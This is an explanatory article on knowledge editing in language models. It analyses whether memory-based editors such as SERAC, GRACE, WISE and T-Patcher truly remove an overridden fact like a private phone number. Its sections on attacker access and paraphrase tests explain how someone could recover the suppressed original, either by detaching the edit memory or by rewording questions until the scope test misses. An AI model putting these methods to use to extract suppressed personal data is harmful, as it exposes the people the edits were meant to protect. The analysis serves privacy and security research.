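# Recovering Overridden Facts from Language Models: What Memory-Based Editing Can and Cannot Protect

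## How language models store facts and how edits override them

Knowledge editing changes how a trained language model answers particular questions without retraining the whole model. Operators use it to correct errors, update outdated facts, and stop a model from giving out information that should never have been in its training data. In *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023) define knowledge editing as modifying a model's stored knowledge by either replacing or removing it, and they mention private personal information as an example of what one might want to remove. Replacing and removing knowledge are different operations, though they can look the same to someone who sees only the model's answers.

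Suppose a web page in a language model's training data contained someone's private phone number, and the model now gives that number when asked how to reach its owner. The owner complains, so the operator arranges for the system to answer that question with a public switchboard number instead. The base model is the trained model before any such intervention, the original answer is the private number, and the replacement answer is the switchboard number. Whether someone can still recover the original answer depends on how the operator made the change and what that person has access to.

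Chatbots have given out private phone numbers. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported that customers of pharmacies and other businesses had contacted a Spanish man at least eight times in three months after the two assistants gave them his number. The cause has not been established, so the case may not involve memorised training data.

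### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current language models are transformers, which first look up a vector for each token in an embedding table and then revise these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

Each layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part (many papers call it the MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, write the step at layer $l$ as

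$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the feed-forward output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, $D$, the output matrix $W_y$ turns the final hidden state of the last token into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

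$$P(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_y h^D)$$

### Where a fact sits

Editing research usually writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). The phone number fits the same form, with its owner as the subject, "has phone number" as the relation and the digits as the object. A model can recall a fact if it predicts the object when given a prompt that names the subject and the relation.

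The best-known evidence on where this recall happens comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements, first normally and then with noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right object by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its value from the normal run. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They propose that feed-forward parts in the middle layers take in an encoding of the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then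 copies what the answer needs.

That picture is incomplete. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) repeated the tracing on Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and found the peak for the subject's last token in the bottom layers, where edits seriously damaged the models' general abilities. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue that the embedding table also holds part of the knowledge. They removed concepts such as Harry Potter from Llama-3.1-8B and then retrained the model on a few related paragraphs. With earlier methods, which change only feed-forward parts, accuracy on questions about the concept returned to 70–76%. When they also edited the embeddings, their best combination kept accuracy to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing.

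A model also seems to finish computing the answer well before it outputs it. *TULIP* (2026) tested this with two models, only one of which had learned a certain set of facts. The other picked the right token 61% of the time. *TULIP* then took a single hidden state from the model that had learned the facts, at an intermediate layer and the last position, copied it into the other model, and let the remaining layers run as usual. Accuracy rose to 100%. Only that vector had changed, so it must already have carried the answer, and the later layers merely read it out.

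### What counts as a successful edit

An edit is a request to make the system give a new answer to a question, give it to rewordings of the question as well, and leave everything else alone. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, put it formally. If $f_0$ is the base model, $x$ the edited prompt, $\tilde{x}$ a paraphrase and $y^*$ the replacement answer, the edited system $f$ should satisfy

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) = y^*, \qquad f(x') = f_0(x') \text{ for unrelated } x'.$$

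An edit's scope is the set of inputs whose answers should change. Three measures follow from this definition, though their names vary between papers: success on the edited prompt (reliability or efficacy), success on paraphrases of it (generalisation), and unchanged answers outside the scope (locality or specificity).

All three measure outputs rather than deletion, and an edit can score well while the original answer remains fairly probable. In the 2022 GPT-2 XL experiments, Meng and colleagues counted an edit as effective if the replacement answer became more probable than the original. By that standard, their method succeeded on essentially every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On the other 3.6%, the replacement was still no more probable than the original. The replacement's average lead also shrank, from 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts to 62.7 on paraphrases.

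A system can score close to the maximum on all three measures without deleting anything. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, HoReN scored 0.99 for reliability, 0.93 for generalisation and 0.99 for locality, yet every weight of the base model was unchanged. Tests of "unlearning", a neighbouring field that tries to make models forget, have much the same weakness. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that a model can refuse every question and so drive the usual score for forgotten text, the word overlap between the model's output and the true answer, towards zero. That score cannot distinguish a model that no longer contains the answer from one that declines to give it.

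### Weight editing and memory-based editing

Weight editing changes the model's existing weights. Memory-based editing leaves them frozen and stores corrections in an edit memory, which may be a list of question-and-answer pairs or a set of added, separately trained parts. A scope test (a classifier, a distance threshold or a router) determines whether a stored correction applies to an incoming question. SERAC, GRACE and WISE, which appear often in this literature, all broadly work this way. Cao and colleagues judged the approach effective, but wrote that SERAC "does not actually edit the knowledge encoded in the parameters".

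Operators still have good practical reasons to choose memory-based editing, because changes to a model's weights interfere with one another as they accumulate. Fang and colleagues applied edits to Llama-3.1-8B one after another and combined the three usual measures into one score between 0 and 1. AlphaEdit, a weight editor designed to limit such interference, fell from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.08 after 10,000. HoReN, a memory-based editor, stayed at or above 0.93 through 50,000 edits. However, memory-based editors have trouble recognising paraphrases. After 1,000 edits, GRACE scored 0.99 on the edited prompts but 0.05 on rewordings of them.

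ROME and MEMIT are the standard weight editors, and most attacks on edited models take them as targets. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the method from the 2022 GPT-2 XL work. It treats $W$, the second matrix in one feed-forward part, as a memory that maps keys to values, so that $Wk \approx v$. The key $k_*$ is the vector that arrives at $W$ when the model reads the last token of the subject's name, averaged over a number of random preceding texts. An optimisation then looks for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new object when it stands in for the feed-forward output at that token. ROME writes the pair into the matrix with the update

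$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and among all matrices with that property $\hat{W}$ disturbs the other stored pairs least. The added term is a single column times a single row, hence "rank-one".

MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts at once. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, but ROME requires an exact match between key and value, while MEMIT uses the best least-squares fit, which can be solved directly for a whole batch of edits. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the requested answer on 96.7% of edited prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases,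 while its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%.

Neither method's objective includes a term for the original answer. Both raise the probability of the replacement, and the original's probability falls because probabilities must sum to one. The edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues observe that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" are separate associations that need separate edits. In the phone number example, an edit to "What is her number?" would not by itself change the answer to "Whose number is this?"

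### Three meanings of "editing the output layer"

People often describe an override as a change to the model's output layer, a phrase that covers three interventions, each of which leaves different things behind.

One way to override a fact is to replace the answer outside the model. The operator checks the question or the finished answer and substitutes other text. Yoon and colleagues classify such guardrails and input or output filters as external filters, since the model's weights stay the same. SERAC also belongs here, because when its scope test finds a match, a separate small model answers in place of the base model.

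Another method attaches a component to a layer, often a late one. HoReN wraps one feed-forward module with a table of keys and values. If the prompt matches a key closely enough, the editor adds the stored value to that layer's output at the prompt's last token, and the later layers process the result. If nothing matches, the base model runs unedited. Even when a key matches, the layers before the attached component compute the same outputs for that prompt as they would without the edit.

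The literal meaning is to rewrite the output matrix. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, show what such a change can look like. They find a few directions $V$ in the final hidden state that separate wanted from unwanted behaviour, and then score tokens as if the output matrix $W_U$ (their symbol for $W_y$) were

$$W_U' = W_U(I - \alpha VV^{\top})$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. The stored matrix never changes, because the system computes the correction afresh at each step it edits. The same algebra describes an edit to the final hidden state just before an untouched output matrix, so even this case sits on the border between changing weights and adding a part. HeadEdit corrects behaviour, such as needless refusals and giving in to a user's false claims, and does not replace individual facts. Facts would be an awkward target, since every token the model produces passes through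 the output matrix.

An experiment on small networks indicates that restoring the original readout would fully undo a change confined to this last step. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks to compress 16 features into 4 numbers and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to suppress the output for one feature. When they let only the readout change, putting back that feature's original readout weights and bias restored the original function exactly. These networks are not language models, but the result follows from algebra, because an unchanged representation and a restored readout together give the original function. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the output vectors of individual feed-forward neurons, so despite its title it is a weight editor like ROME and leaves the output matrix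 unchanged.

### What an attacker can get hold of

Whether an original answer is safe depends on who is looking for it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, distinguish black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and receive outputs, from white-box access, where the attacker has the weights and can inspect hidden states. For memory-based editing a finer division is useful:

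- Text only. The attacker types questions and reads answers, like any user of a chatbot.
- Text with token probabilities. The service also returns the scores of candidate tokens, so an original answer in second place becomes visible. He and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's outputs, and did so substantially better with access to next-token distributions.
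- The weights of the edited model. The attacker can run it, read every hidden state and alter any part.
- The weights from both before and after the edit. Anyone in this position can simply ask the base model for the original answer. What the comparison adds is a way to find out which facts the operator changed.
- The edit memory itself, meaning the stored corrections or the added parts.

This is not a strict ladder. A leaked database could expose the edit memory to someone who has no weights at all.

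Attackers may also collect several guesses. Patil and colleagues count an attack as successful if the right answer is among $B$ candidates, and call $B$ the attack budget. They reason that an attacker might be able to try each candidate as a password or harass someone at several possible addresses.

### Suppression and erasure

A suppressed fact is hard to elicit but can still be recovered from the model, whereas an erased fact has been removed, so the model no longer helps anyone recover it. If the model gives the switchboard number for every wording of the question but the private number can still be read from a hidden state, the operator has only suppressed the private number. An edit that weakens a fact's internal trace without removing it falls somewhere between suppression and erasure. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), behavioural suppression holds against black-box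 attackers under standard conditions, but true forgetting would also have to hold against attackers who have the weights, and achieving that in large models remains an open problem.

Output tests cannot distinguish suppression from deletion, but researchers who have examined models' internals have mostly found suppression. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and could restore most of the supposedly forgotten classes by steering internal features. For language models, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on each layer's hidden states and concluded that current unlearning methods work mainly by making the model's own readout unresponsive to the sensitive content, which stays in the hidden states.

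Erasure is much harder to demonstrate, because a failed search may only mean the search was too weak. For example, when Samanta and colleagues let the internal representation of the miniature networks change along with the readout, restoring the old bias no longer recovered the silenced feature, and a simple linear probe of the hidden state did barely better than chance (0.511, where 0.5 is guessing). But more flexible predictors still detected traces of the feature.

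## What follows from leaving the weights unchanged

A memory-based editor has to give the base model's answer to every question outside the scope of its edits, and the simplest way to do that is to keep the base model and run it. The old fact then remains in the unchanged weights, so an attacker doesn't have to search an altered network for traces of it, as they would after a weight edit. How hard the fact is to recover depends on how each editor computes an answer. The first case to consider is an attacker who has all the files of the edited system.

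The crudest version is a lookup table that overrides known bad answers. *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen et al., 2023) describes such manual caches as one of the most common fixes for a deployed model, and notes that even a slight change in wording can defeat them. The editors below replace exact matching with methods that tolerate rewording.

### SERAC: a second model answers

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which adds three parts to a base model without changing its weights. A cache stores the edits as plain text, typically a question followed by its new answer. A scope classifier $g$ takes a stored edit $z$ and the incoming question $x$, and estimates the probability that $x$ is within the scope of $z$. A counterfactual model $h$, usually much smaller than the base model, takes the stored edit and the question and produces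 the answer that would be right if the edit were true.

For each question the system scores every stored edit and keeps the one with the highest score, $z^*$. With $\beta = g(z^*, x)$ for that score, the output is

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{base}}(x) & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } \beta \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

If the cache is empty, $\tilde f(x) = f_{\text{base}}(x)$ by definition, so an attacker with the files can restore the base model exactly by emptying the cache. Loading the base weights without the other two networks has the same result.

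Training SERAC's classifier and counterfactual model requires the base model's tokenizer, but not its weights, activations or gradients. Because SERAC changes nothing inside the base model, the same editor can work with several models. Mitchell and colleagues trained it once and attached it to T5 language models of several sizes. Edit success on their standard question-answering task stayed above 0.99 for all of them.

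The base model also does not run when a question is in scope. In the question-answering experiments, the base model alone took 87 milliseconds per question, while the edited system took 31 on in-scope questions because it ran the smaller counterfactual model instead. So neither the text of the reply nor its token probabilities can contain information from the base model, though the counterfactual model might leak the original answer if its own training included it. Against someone who can only ask questions, this is better protection than the other editors in this section offer, provided the classifier recognises the question.

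### A worked example

Suppose the base model has learned Dr Ruiz's private number, 555-0147. The operator stores a correction that gives the clinic's switchboard number instead: "What is Dr Ruiz's phone number? 555-0100". The doctor, the numbers and the scores that follow are invented.

A user asks, "What number do I call to reach Dr Ruiz?" The classifier scores this question 0.93 against the stored correction. Because the score is above 0.5, the counterfactual model takes the correction as input and outputs 555-0100.

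Another user writes, "Dr Ruiz isn't in today, which digits do I dial for the house?" This scores 0.41, so the question goes to the unedited base model. If that model would have answered this wording with 555-0147 before the edit, it still does. Protection stops abruptly rather than fading as the score drops, so even a question that scores 0.49 gets none.

The operator could lower the threshold to 0.4 and catch this question, but more unrelated questions would then go to the counterfactual model, which answers them poorly. In a harder version of the question-answering test, that model correctly answered 12.3% of the easy out-of-scope questions and 4.2% of the hard ones. The classifier was right on 85.5% of the hard in-scope questions, so it does miss some real paraphrases.

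A third person never uses the service and copies the base model's weight file. The file contains no cache and no classifier. Asked the first user's question, the copied model gives whatever it gave before the edit, which here is 555-0147. The score of 0.93 is irrelevant because nothing computes it. Each SERAC edit takes up about 3 kilobytes, stored apart from a base model that needed almost 3 gigabytes of memory in these experiments, so it is easy to take one without the other. (Taking the cache alone is a different attack, since it lists what the operator corrected.)

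### GRACE: a stored vector at one layer

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, put the memory inside the network but still leave every weight alone. They wrap one layer $l$ with a codebook, and each entry in it has three parts. The key $K_i$ is the hidden state that reached the layer when the model read the edited question. The value $V_i$ is a vector trained so that the remaining layers turn it into the new answer. The radius $\epsilon_i$ sets how close another question's hidden state must come to the key for the edit to apply. If $i^*$ is the entry whose key lies nearest to the incoming hidden state, and $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the layer's output is

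$$h^l = \begin{cases} V_{i^*} & \text{if } d(h^{l-1}, K_{i^*}) < \epsilon_{i^*} \\ f^l(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In models that generate text, GRACE makes this replacement only at the last token of the prompt.

The radii change as edits accumulate. An edit far from every existing key gets a new entry with a default radius. If an edit is close to a key that already has the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius to include it. If the nearby key has a different answer, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. In one test, 1,000 edits to a T5 model with 60 million parameters needed 137 keys, and the codebook came to 0.35% of the model's size.

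The second line of the formula is the base model's own layer, which has to be in the file because every unmatched question passes through it. An attacker only has to remove the codebook to get the base model back, because the second line then always applies. Hartvigsen and colleagues present the removable codebook as a benefit, because the operator can detach and inspect it, and "edits can easily be undone without impacting the model".

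Unlike SERAC, GRACE runs the base model on an in-scope question up to layer $l$, where a stored vector replaces the layer's output. Someone with the files can undo this by sending the incoming hidden state through the original layer. HoReN, by Fang and colleagues, adds the stored value to the output instead of replacing the output, so subtracting that value is enough.

### WISE: a second copy of one matrix

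A GRACE entry is a single vector, and it generalises poorly to paraphrases. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, give the edits more room. They copy the second matrix $W_v$ of one feed-forward part and train only the copy, $W_{v'}$, which they call the side memory. A router then picks one of the two matrices for each input. If $a(x)$ is the vector that arrives at this matrix, the router measures how far apart the two outputs would be:

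$$\Delta(x) = \lVert a(x)\,(W_{v'} - W_v) \rVert_2$$

$$\text{FFN}_{\text{out}}(x) = \begin{cases} a(x)\,W_{v'} & \text{if } \Delta(x) > \epsilon \\ a(x)\,W_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training pushes $\Delta$ up on edited questions and down on unrelated ones. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the smallest value recorded for any edited question.

An operator worried about leaks can't ship only the side copy and delete the original matrix, because the router uses $W_v$ on every input to compute $\Delta$, and the model uses it to answer unrelated questions. Storing the difference $W_{v'} - W_v$ instead wouldn't help, because subtracting it from $W_{v'}$ gives $W_v$ again. Any working WISE system therefore contains the complete base model, and an attacker can recover it by always taking the second case. Wang and colleagues again count this as an advantage. They write that users can discard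 the side memory if edits turn out to be unnecessary or harmful, whereas edits made directly to the weights are hard to trace and withdraw.

A later design makes the separation even plainer. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, keep the original matrix $W_0$ and add a second matrix $W_m$ that starts out as all zeros. For a question that matches a stored edit, the layer computes

$$W_0\,a + W_m\,(m \odot a)$$

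where $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones that selects the part of the memory belonging to that edit. For any other question it computes $W_0\,a$ alone. Setting $W_m$ back to zero makes the two cases identical. Even on a matched question, the original layer's contribution is still there in full as the first term of the sum.

### T-Patcher: extra neurons at the end

Transformer-Patcher, or T-Patcher, freezes all the original parameters and adds neurons to the last feed-forward part. It uses one neuron for each wrong classification, or one for each wrongly generated token. Each added neuron has a key $k_p$, a bias $b_p$ and a value $v_p$. If $q$ is the vector entering the feed-forward part, the patched output is

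$$\text{FFN}_p(q) = \text{FFN}(q) + a_p v_p, \qquad a_p = \text{Act}(q \cdot k_p + b_p)$$

where Act is the layer's usual activation function. Training makes $q \cdot k_p + b_p$ positive on the mistake and pushes it below a threshold on other inputs, so the activation doubles as the scope test. With the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, an inactive patch adds nothing. With the smoother GeLU function, Huang and colleagues tolerate leftover activations of about 0.004 in size, so unrelated outputs may differ very slightly from the base model's.

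Deleting the added neurons removes both the correction and the small residue, leaving $\text{FFN}(q)$. The neurons are also easy to find, because each patch makes the layer one neuron wider, so anyone who knows the base model's dimensions can see how many the operator added.

Huang and colleagues chose the last layer because no later component can cancel an edit there, which makes the correction reliable. It also means that nearly all of the base model's computation runs unedited before the patch acts.

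### In-context editing: a correction in the prompt

The last method adds nothing to the network. The operator puts the correction into the text the model reads. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the augmented prompt as

$$P^* = P + \langle d_1, d_2, \ldots, d_n \rangle$$

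where $P$ is the original prompt and each $d_i$ is a short demonstration. COPY demonstrations state the new fact ("The newest iPhone is → iPhone 17"), UPDATE demonstrations state it in other words, and RETAIN demonstrations state a neighbouring fact that should stay as it is, such as the name of the newest iPad. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) classes this approach as memory-based, alongside SERAC. The correction need not be readable prose, either: *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) replaces the long demonstrations with special tokens tuned to have the same effect.

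Like SERAC, in-context editing works without access to the weights. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) applied it to GPT-3, a closed model with 175 billion parameters. An attacker who has the weights can leave the correction out of the prompt, but an outside user can't if the service inserts it after the question arrives.

Outside users have one advantage because the base model itself produces the answer, so the correction has to override what the model already learned. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that too many unhelpful RETAIN demonstrations can push the model back to its outdated knowledge. Even with Wang and colleagues' new method, Llama-3.2-3B gave the requested answer on 91.1% of edited prompts and 77.7% of paraphrases.

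### Hidden states before the edited layer

GRACE, WISE and T-Patcher each intervene at a single layer, so one derivation covers all three. Let $F_l$ be layer $l$ of the base model, so that $h^l = F_l(h^{l-1})$, where $h^0$ is the input embeddings. Suppose an editor changes only the computation at layer $k$, and let $\tilde h^l$ be the hidden states of the edited system.

Both systems look up the same embeddings, so $\tilde h^0 = h^0$. Now take any layer $l$ before $k$ and assume that the two systems agree on its input. The layer itself is the same in both, so

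$$\tilde h^l = F_l(\tilde h^{l-1}) = F_l(h^{l-1}) = h^l$$

Starting at layer 1 and repeating the step up to layer $k-1$ gives

$$\tilde h^l = h^l \quad \text{for every } l < k$$

These states are exactly equal in the base model and the edited system at every token position. Any technique that can read the original answer from one of them in the base model will therefore work equally well in the edited system, without anyone having to find or remove the edit.

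The result holds only when the edited and original models receive the same input, which during text generation includes the tokens already produced. Once the edited model outputs the first digit that differs from the private number, their inputs differ and their hidden states can diverge. An attacker who controls the model can avoid this by feeding both versions the same tokens.

Memory-based editing methods also rely on the hidden states before the memory staying the same after an edit. GRACE recognises an edited question by comparing its hidden state with a stored one, which only works if the question produces the same state as it did at the time of the edit. Wang and colleagues explain that MEMOIR can look up an edited prompt because the layers before the memory stay frozen, so the prompt yields the same mask at inference as it did during editing.

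How much of the base model's work survives in a single run on an in-scope question depends on the editor:

| Editor | What differs first | What still runs as in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | A different model answers | Nothing, since the base model does not run |
| GRACE | The chosen layer's output at the prompt's last token | All earlier layers |
| WISE | The chosen layer's feed-forward output | All earlier layers and the chosen layer's attention |
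| T-Patcher | The last layer's feed-forward output | All earlier layers and the last layer's attention |
| In-context editing | The text the model reads | The weights are the same, but hidden states can differ from the first layer onward |

The table understates how much GRACE leaves unchanged in a typical chatbot model. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change at the prompt's last token leaves the hidden states of earlier tokens the same at every layer, including the layers after the edit.

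ROME and MEMIT also leave everything before the first edited layer unchanged. But a memory-based edit lets an attacker run the original version of the edited layer $k$ and every layer after it, which amounts to running the base model. This isn't possible after a ROME edit, because the original matrix is no longer in the file and its output can't simply be recomputed.

Experiments have to determine whether the unchanged states contain the answer. A very early edit would leave few of them, and the model may not have retrieved the fact by then. But WISE works best late in the network. Wang and colleagues tested edits at different layers of LLaMA-2-7B, which are numbered 0 to 31. Edits at layers 0, 1 and 31 failed, with locality as low as 0.096. Editing layer 26 gave 80% success on both edited prompts and paraphrases, with perfect locality. An edit there leaves the first 26 layers unchanged,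 and the *TULIP* experiment described earlier found a complete answer in a hidden state at an intermediate layer.

### What happens if the edit is in the output matrix

The output matrix is applied after the last layer, so editing it leaves all the hidden states unchanged. A two-word vocabulary is enough to illustrate this.

Suppose the prompt is "Barcelona is a city in", and the model's final hidden state is $(2, 1)$. The output matrix has one row per word, $(1, 0)$ for Spain and $(0, 1)$ for France. Each word's score is its row multiplied by the hidden state:

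$$\text{Spain: } 1 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 1 = 2, \qquad \text{France: } 0 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$$

After softmax, Spain has a probability of about 73% and France 27%. To make the model answer "France", the operator sets Spain's row to $(0, 0)$. Spain's score drops to 0 while France's stays at 1, so the probabilities swap. The answer has changed, but the hidden state is still $(2, 1)$.

By comparison, the prompt "Lyon is a city in" might have the hidden state $(1, 2)$. Both prompts now produce "France". Anyone who can see the hidden states can still tell the prompts apart, because the first number is larger for Barcelona and the second is larger for Lyon. Restoring Spain's row brings back the original scores exactly. An attacker without that row could estimate its direction from other prompts whose answer is known to be Spain.

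The edit also does a lot of unwanted damage. Take "Seville is a city in", with a hidden state of $(3, 1)$. The base model scores Spain 3 and France 1. After the edit the scores are 0 and 1, so Seville moves to France as well. Spain's row has no connection to Barcelona in particular. The model uses it whenever it considers writing "Spain", and setting it to zero lowers the score of "Spain" everywhere the model previously gave that answer, since a winning score in this example is positive. The answer flips whenever France's score is above zero. (With a hidden state of $(3, -1)$, Spain would still win, by 0 to −1, so the edit isn't even a dependable way to ban the word.)

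The problem is worse for phone numbers because they consist of ordinary digits. A model that could no longer produce the token "7" would fail at many unrelated tasks.

Practical editors therefore use the altered row when a scope test matches the question and the original row otherwise. The original row then has to stay in the file, and the output-matrix edit becomes another two-case formula like those of SERAC, GRACE and WISE. Locality depends on how well the scope test works. When Wang and colleagues trained WISE without the loss that teaches its router to separate edited from unrelated questions, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.72.

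### How far the argument goes

An attacker who has the files can extract the original answer from the edited system as easily as from the base model. They can simply remove or ignore the added part, then use any attack that works on the base model. This follows from the design, so it needs no experiment.

Removing the edit restores the base model's answers, whether or not they are true, and the private number may have been hard to extract even before the edit. The model may have memorised it so weakly that it appears only after a particular sentence from the training data. The model may also produce several plausible numbers, with nothing to indicate which is right, or it may never have memorised the number at all. Before any edits, LLaMA-2-7B had an accuracy of 0.36 on the questions used to test WISE, so in many such cases an attacker would recover a wrong answer.

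The argument also depends on the attacker being able to bypass the added component. Someone typing questions into a hosted service can't empty its cache or detach its codebook, and can only look for wordings that the scope test misses. The GRACE paper describes one limitation that ordinary wording can expose. If an operator changes the answer to "the latest pandemic in the U.S." from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic doesn't change. Related questions can therefore bypass the edit and draw on the base model's old knowledge.

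Finally, deleting the added parts restores the base model only if the base weights are still in the system. Mitchell and colleagues note that SERAC's cache could grow without limit, and suggest periodically training a "student" copy of the base model to imitate the whole edited system, after which the operator could empty the cache. The corrections would then be in the student's weights. If the operator distributed only the student, deletion would no longer restore the base model, and someone would have to test the student to find out whether the old answer survived.

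### What the designers wanted

The editors were designed to make corrections cheap and stable, so it would be unfair to call any of this a flaw in them. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that training LLaMA took 21 days on 2,048 processors and cost over $2.4 million, which makes it impractical to retrain such a model each time a fact changes. They intended GRACE for quick fixes between larger rounds of retraining. Huang and colleagues were concerned with errors in live services, where one wrong answer can mislead many users before the next update, and they cite a mistaken automatic translation that led to a person's arrest.

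The methods do well by that standard. WISE with a single side memory adds 0.64% to the parameter count and about 3% to the running time. After 1,000 successive edits, LLaMA-2-7B with WISE still gave the new answer on 77% of edited prompts, compared with 1% with ROME, and WISE left unrelated answers unchanged. GRACE made a small T5 model 1.32 times slower, but the slowdown did not increase as the codebook grew.

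An operator who stores a wrong correction in a memory-based editor can delete it and get the previous behaviour back exactly. Being able to undo edits can also protect the public from the operator. Mitchell and colleagues warn that oppressive governments might require companies to edit chatbots to produce propaganda on particular topics. If a company did this with a memory-based editor, anyone with a copy of the base weights could still find out what the model said before.

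## Tests that question memory-based edits from outside

Someone using a hosted chatbot can't detach its edit memory, but can keep rewording a question until the scope test misses it. The base model then answers as it did before the edit, though it may not give the original answer for every wording. If $p$ is the probability that the scope test misses a question and $q$ is the probability that the base model then gives the original answer, a single question leaks that answer with probability $pq$.

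Most published tests measure how often the edited system gives the replacement answer to a paraphrase, rather than how often it leaks the original. When it fails to give the replacement, it may have returned the original answer, a third answer, or a garbled one. The failure rates below are therefore upper bounds on the leak rate for the wordings tested, and the true rate could be much lower.

### SERAC and questions that follow from an edit

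Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC with ten edits at a time. It answered plain rewordings correctly 98.6% of the time. Success fell to 91.3% on a harder test that added questions that follow from an edit without repeating it. For example, after an edit that makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister, the system should also name the country Johnson leads and answer "false" when asked whether Theresa May holds the office.

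Most of the failures came from the scope classifier. On the hard in-scope questions, SERAC's counterfactual model was right 98.7% of the time when it received the relevant edit. But the classifier classified only 85.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 98.5% of the easy ones, so about one hard question in seven would go to the model the operator wanted to override.

A better classifier closes much of this gap. SERAC's default classifier turns the question and each stored edit into separate vectors and measures the distance between them. A slower version that reads the question and the edit together raised success on the hard test from 92.1% to 98.3%, while a larger network with the default design reached only 94.5%. Even the slower version missed 9.1% of in-scope claims on a separate fact-checking task, where edits often differ by a single number.

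A true/false question that gets past the classifier can confirm a phone number, though it doesn't reveal one. An attacker with a few candidate numbers for Dr Ruiz, the invented doctor from the earlier example, could use such questions to choose between them.

### GRACE and WISE on reworded questions

GRACE retains its edits very well. Hartvigsen and colleagues applied 1,000 edits to a small T5 model using zsRE, a collection of factual questions with paraphrases. GRACE then scored 0.96 on its past edits, measured by word overlap with the right answer. Defer, a baseline they modelled on SERAC and adapted to their setting, scored 0.31. Both this score and Defer's 0.72 on the model's original test questions matched those of the unedited T5, so Defer's scope test had probably almost stopped triggering.

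*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) likewise calls SERAC unsuitable for long sequences of edits because it forgets earlier ones. But Mitchell and colleagues' version simply adds each edit to its cache, so the result is the same whether the edits arrive together or one by one. The forgetting may come from how later studies adapted the method.

The number of keys GRACE uses also gives some idea of how far each edit reaches. In the T5 test, one key served about seven edits. In another test, Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected 1,392 sentences in biographies for GPT2-XL, and GRACE used 1,341 keys, nearly one per edit. They attribute this to every corrected sentence being different, since GRACE only widens an existing key for an edit with the same answer. We therefore can't tell from the count whether a key would match a paraphrase of its own edit.

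Tests from 2026 measured that directly. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, edited 1,000 facts that change over time, such as who heads a city's government. The edited prompts named a date. They then tried paraphrases, and also asked for the current answer without mentioning a date. With Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) and real changes of fact, the edited systems gave the new answer this often:

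| Prompt | Unedited model | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited wording | 9.5% | 95.1% | 9.0% |
| Paraphrase | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| No date mentioned | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.9% |

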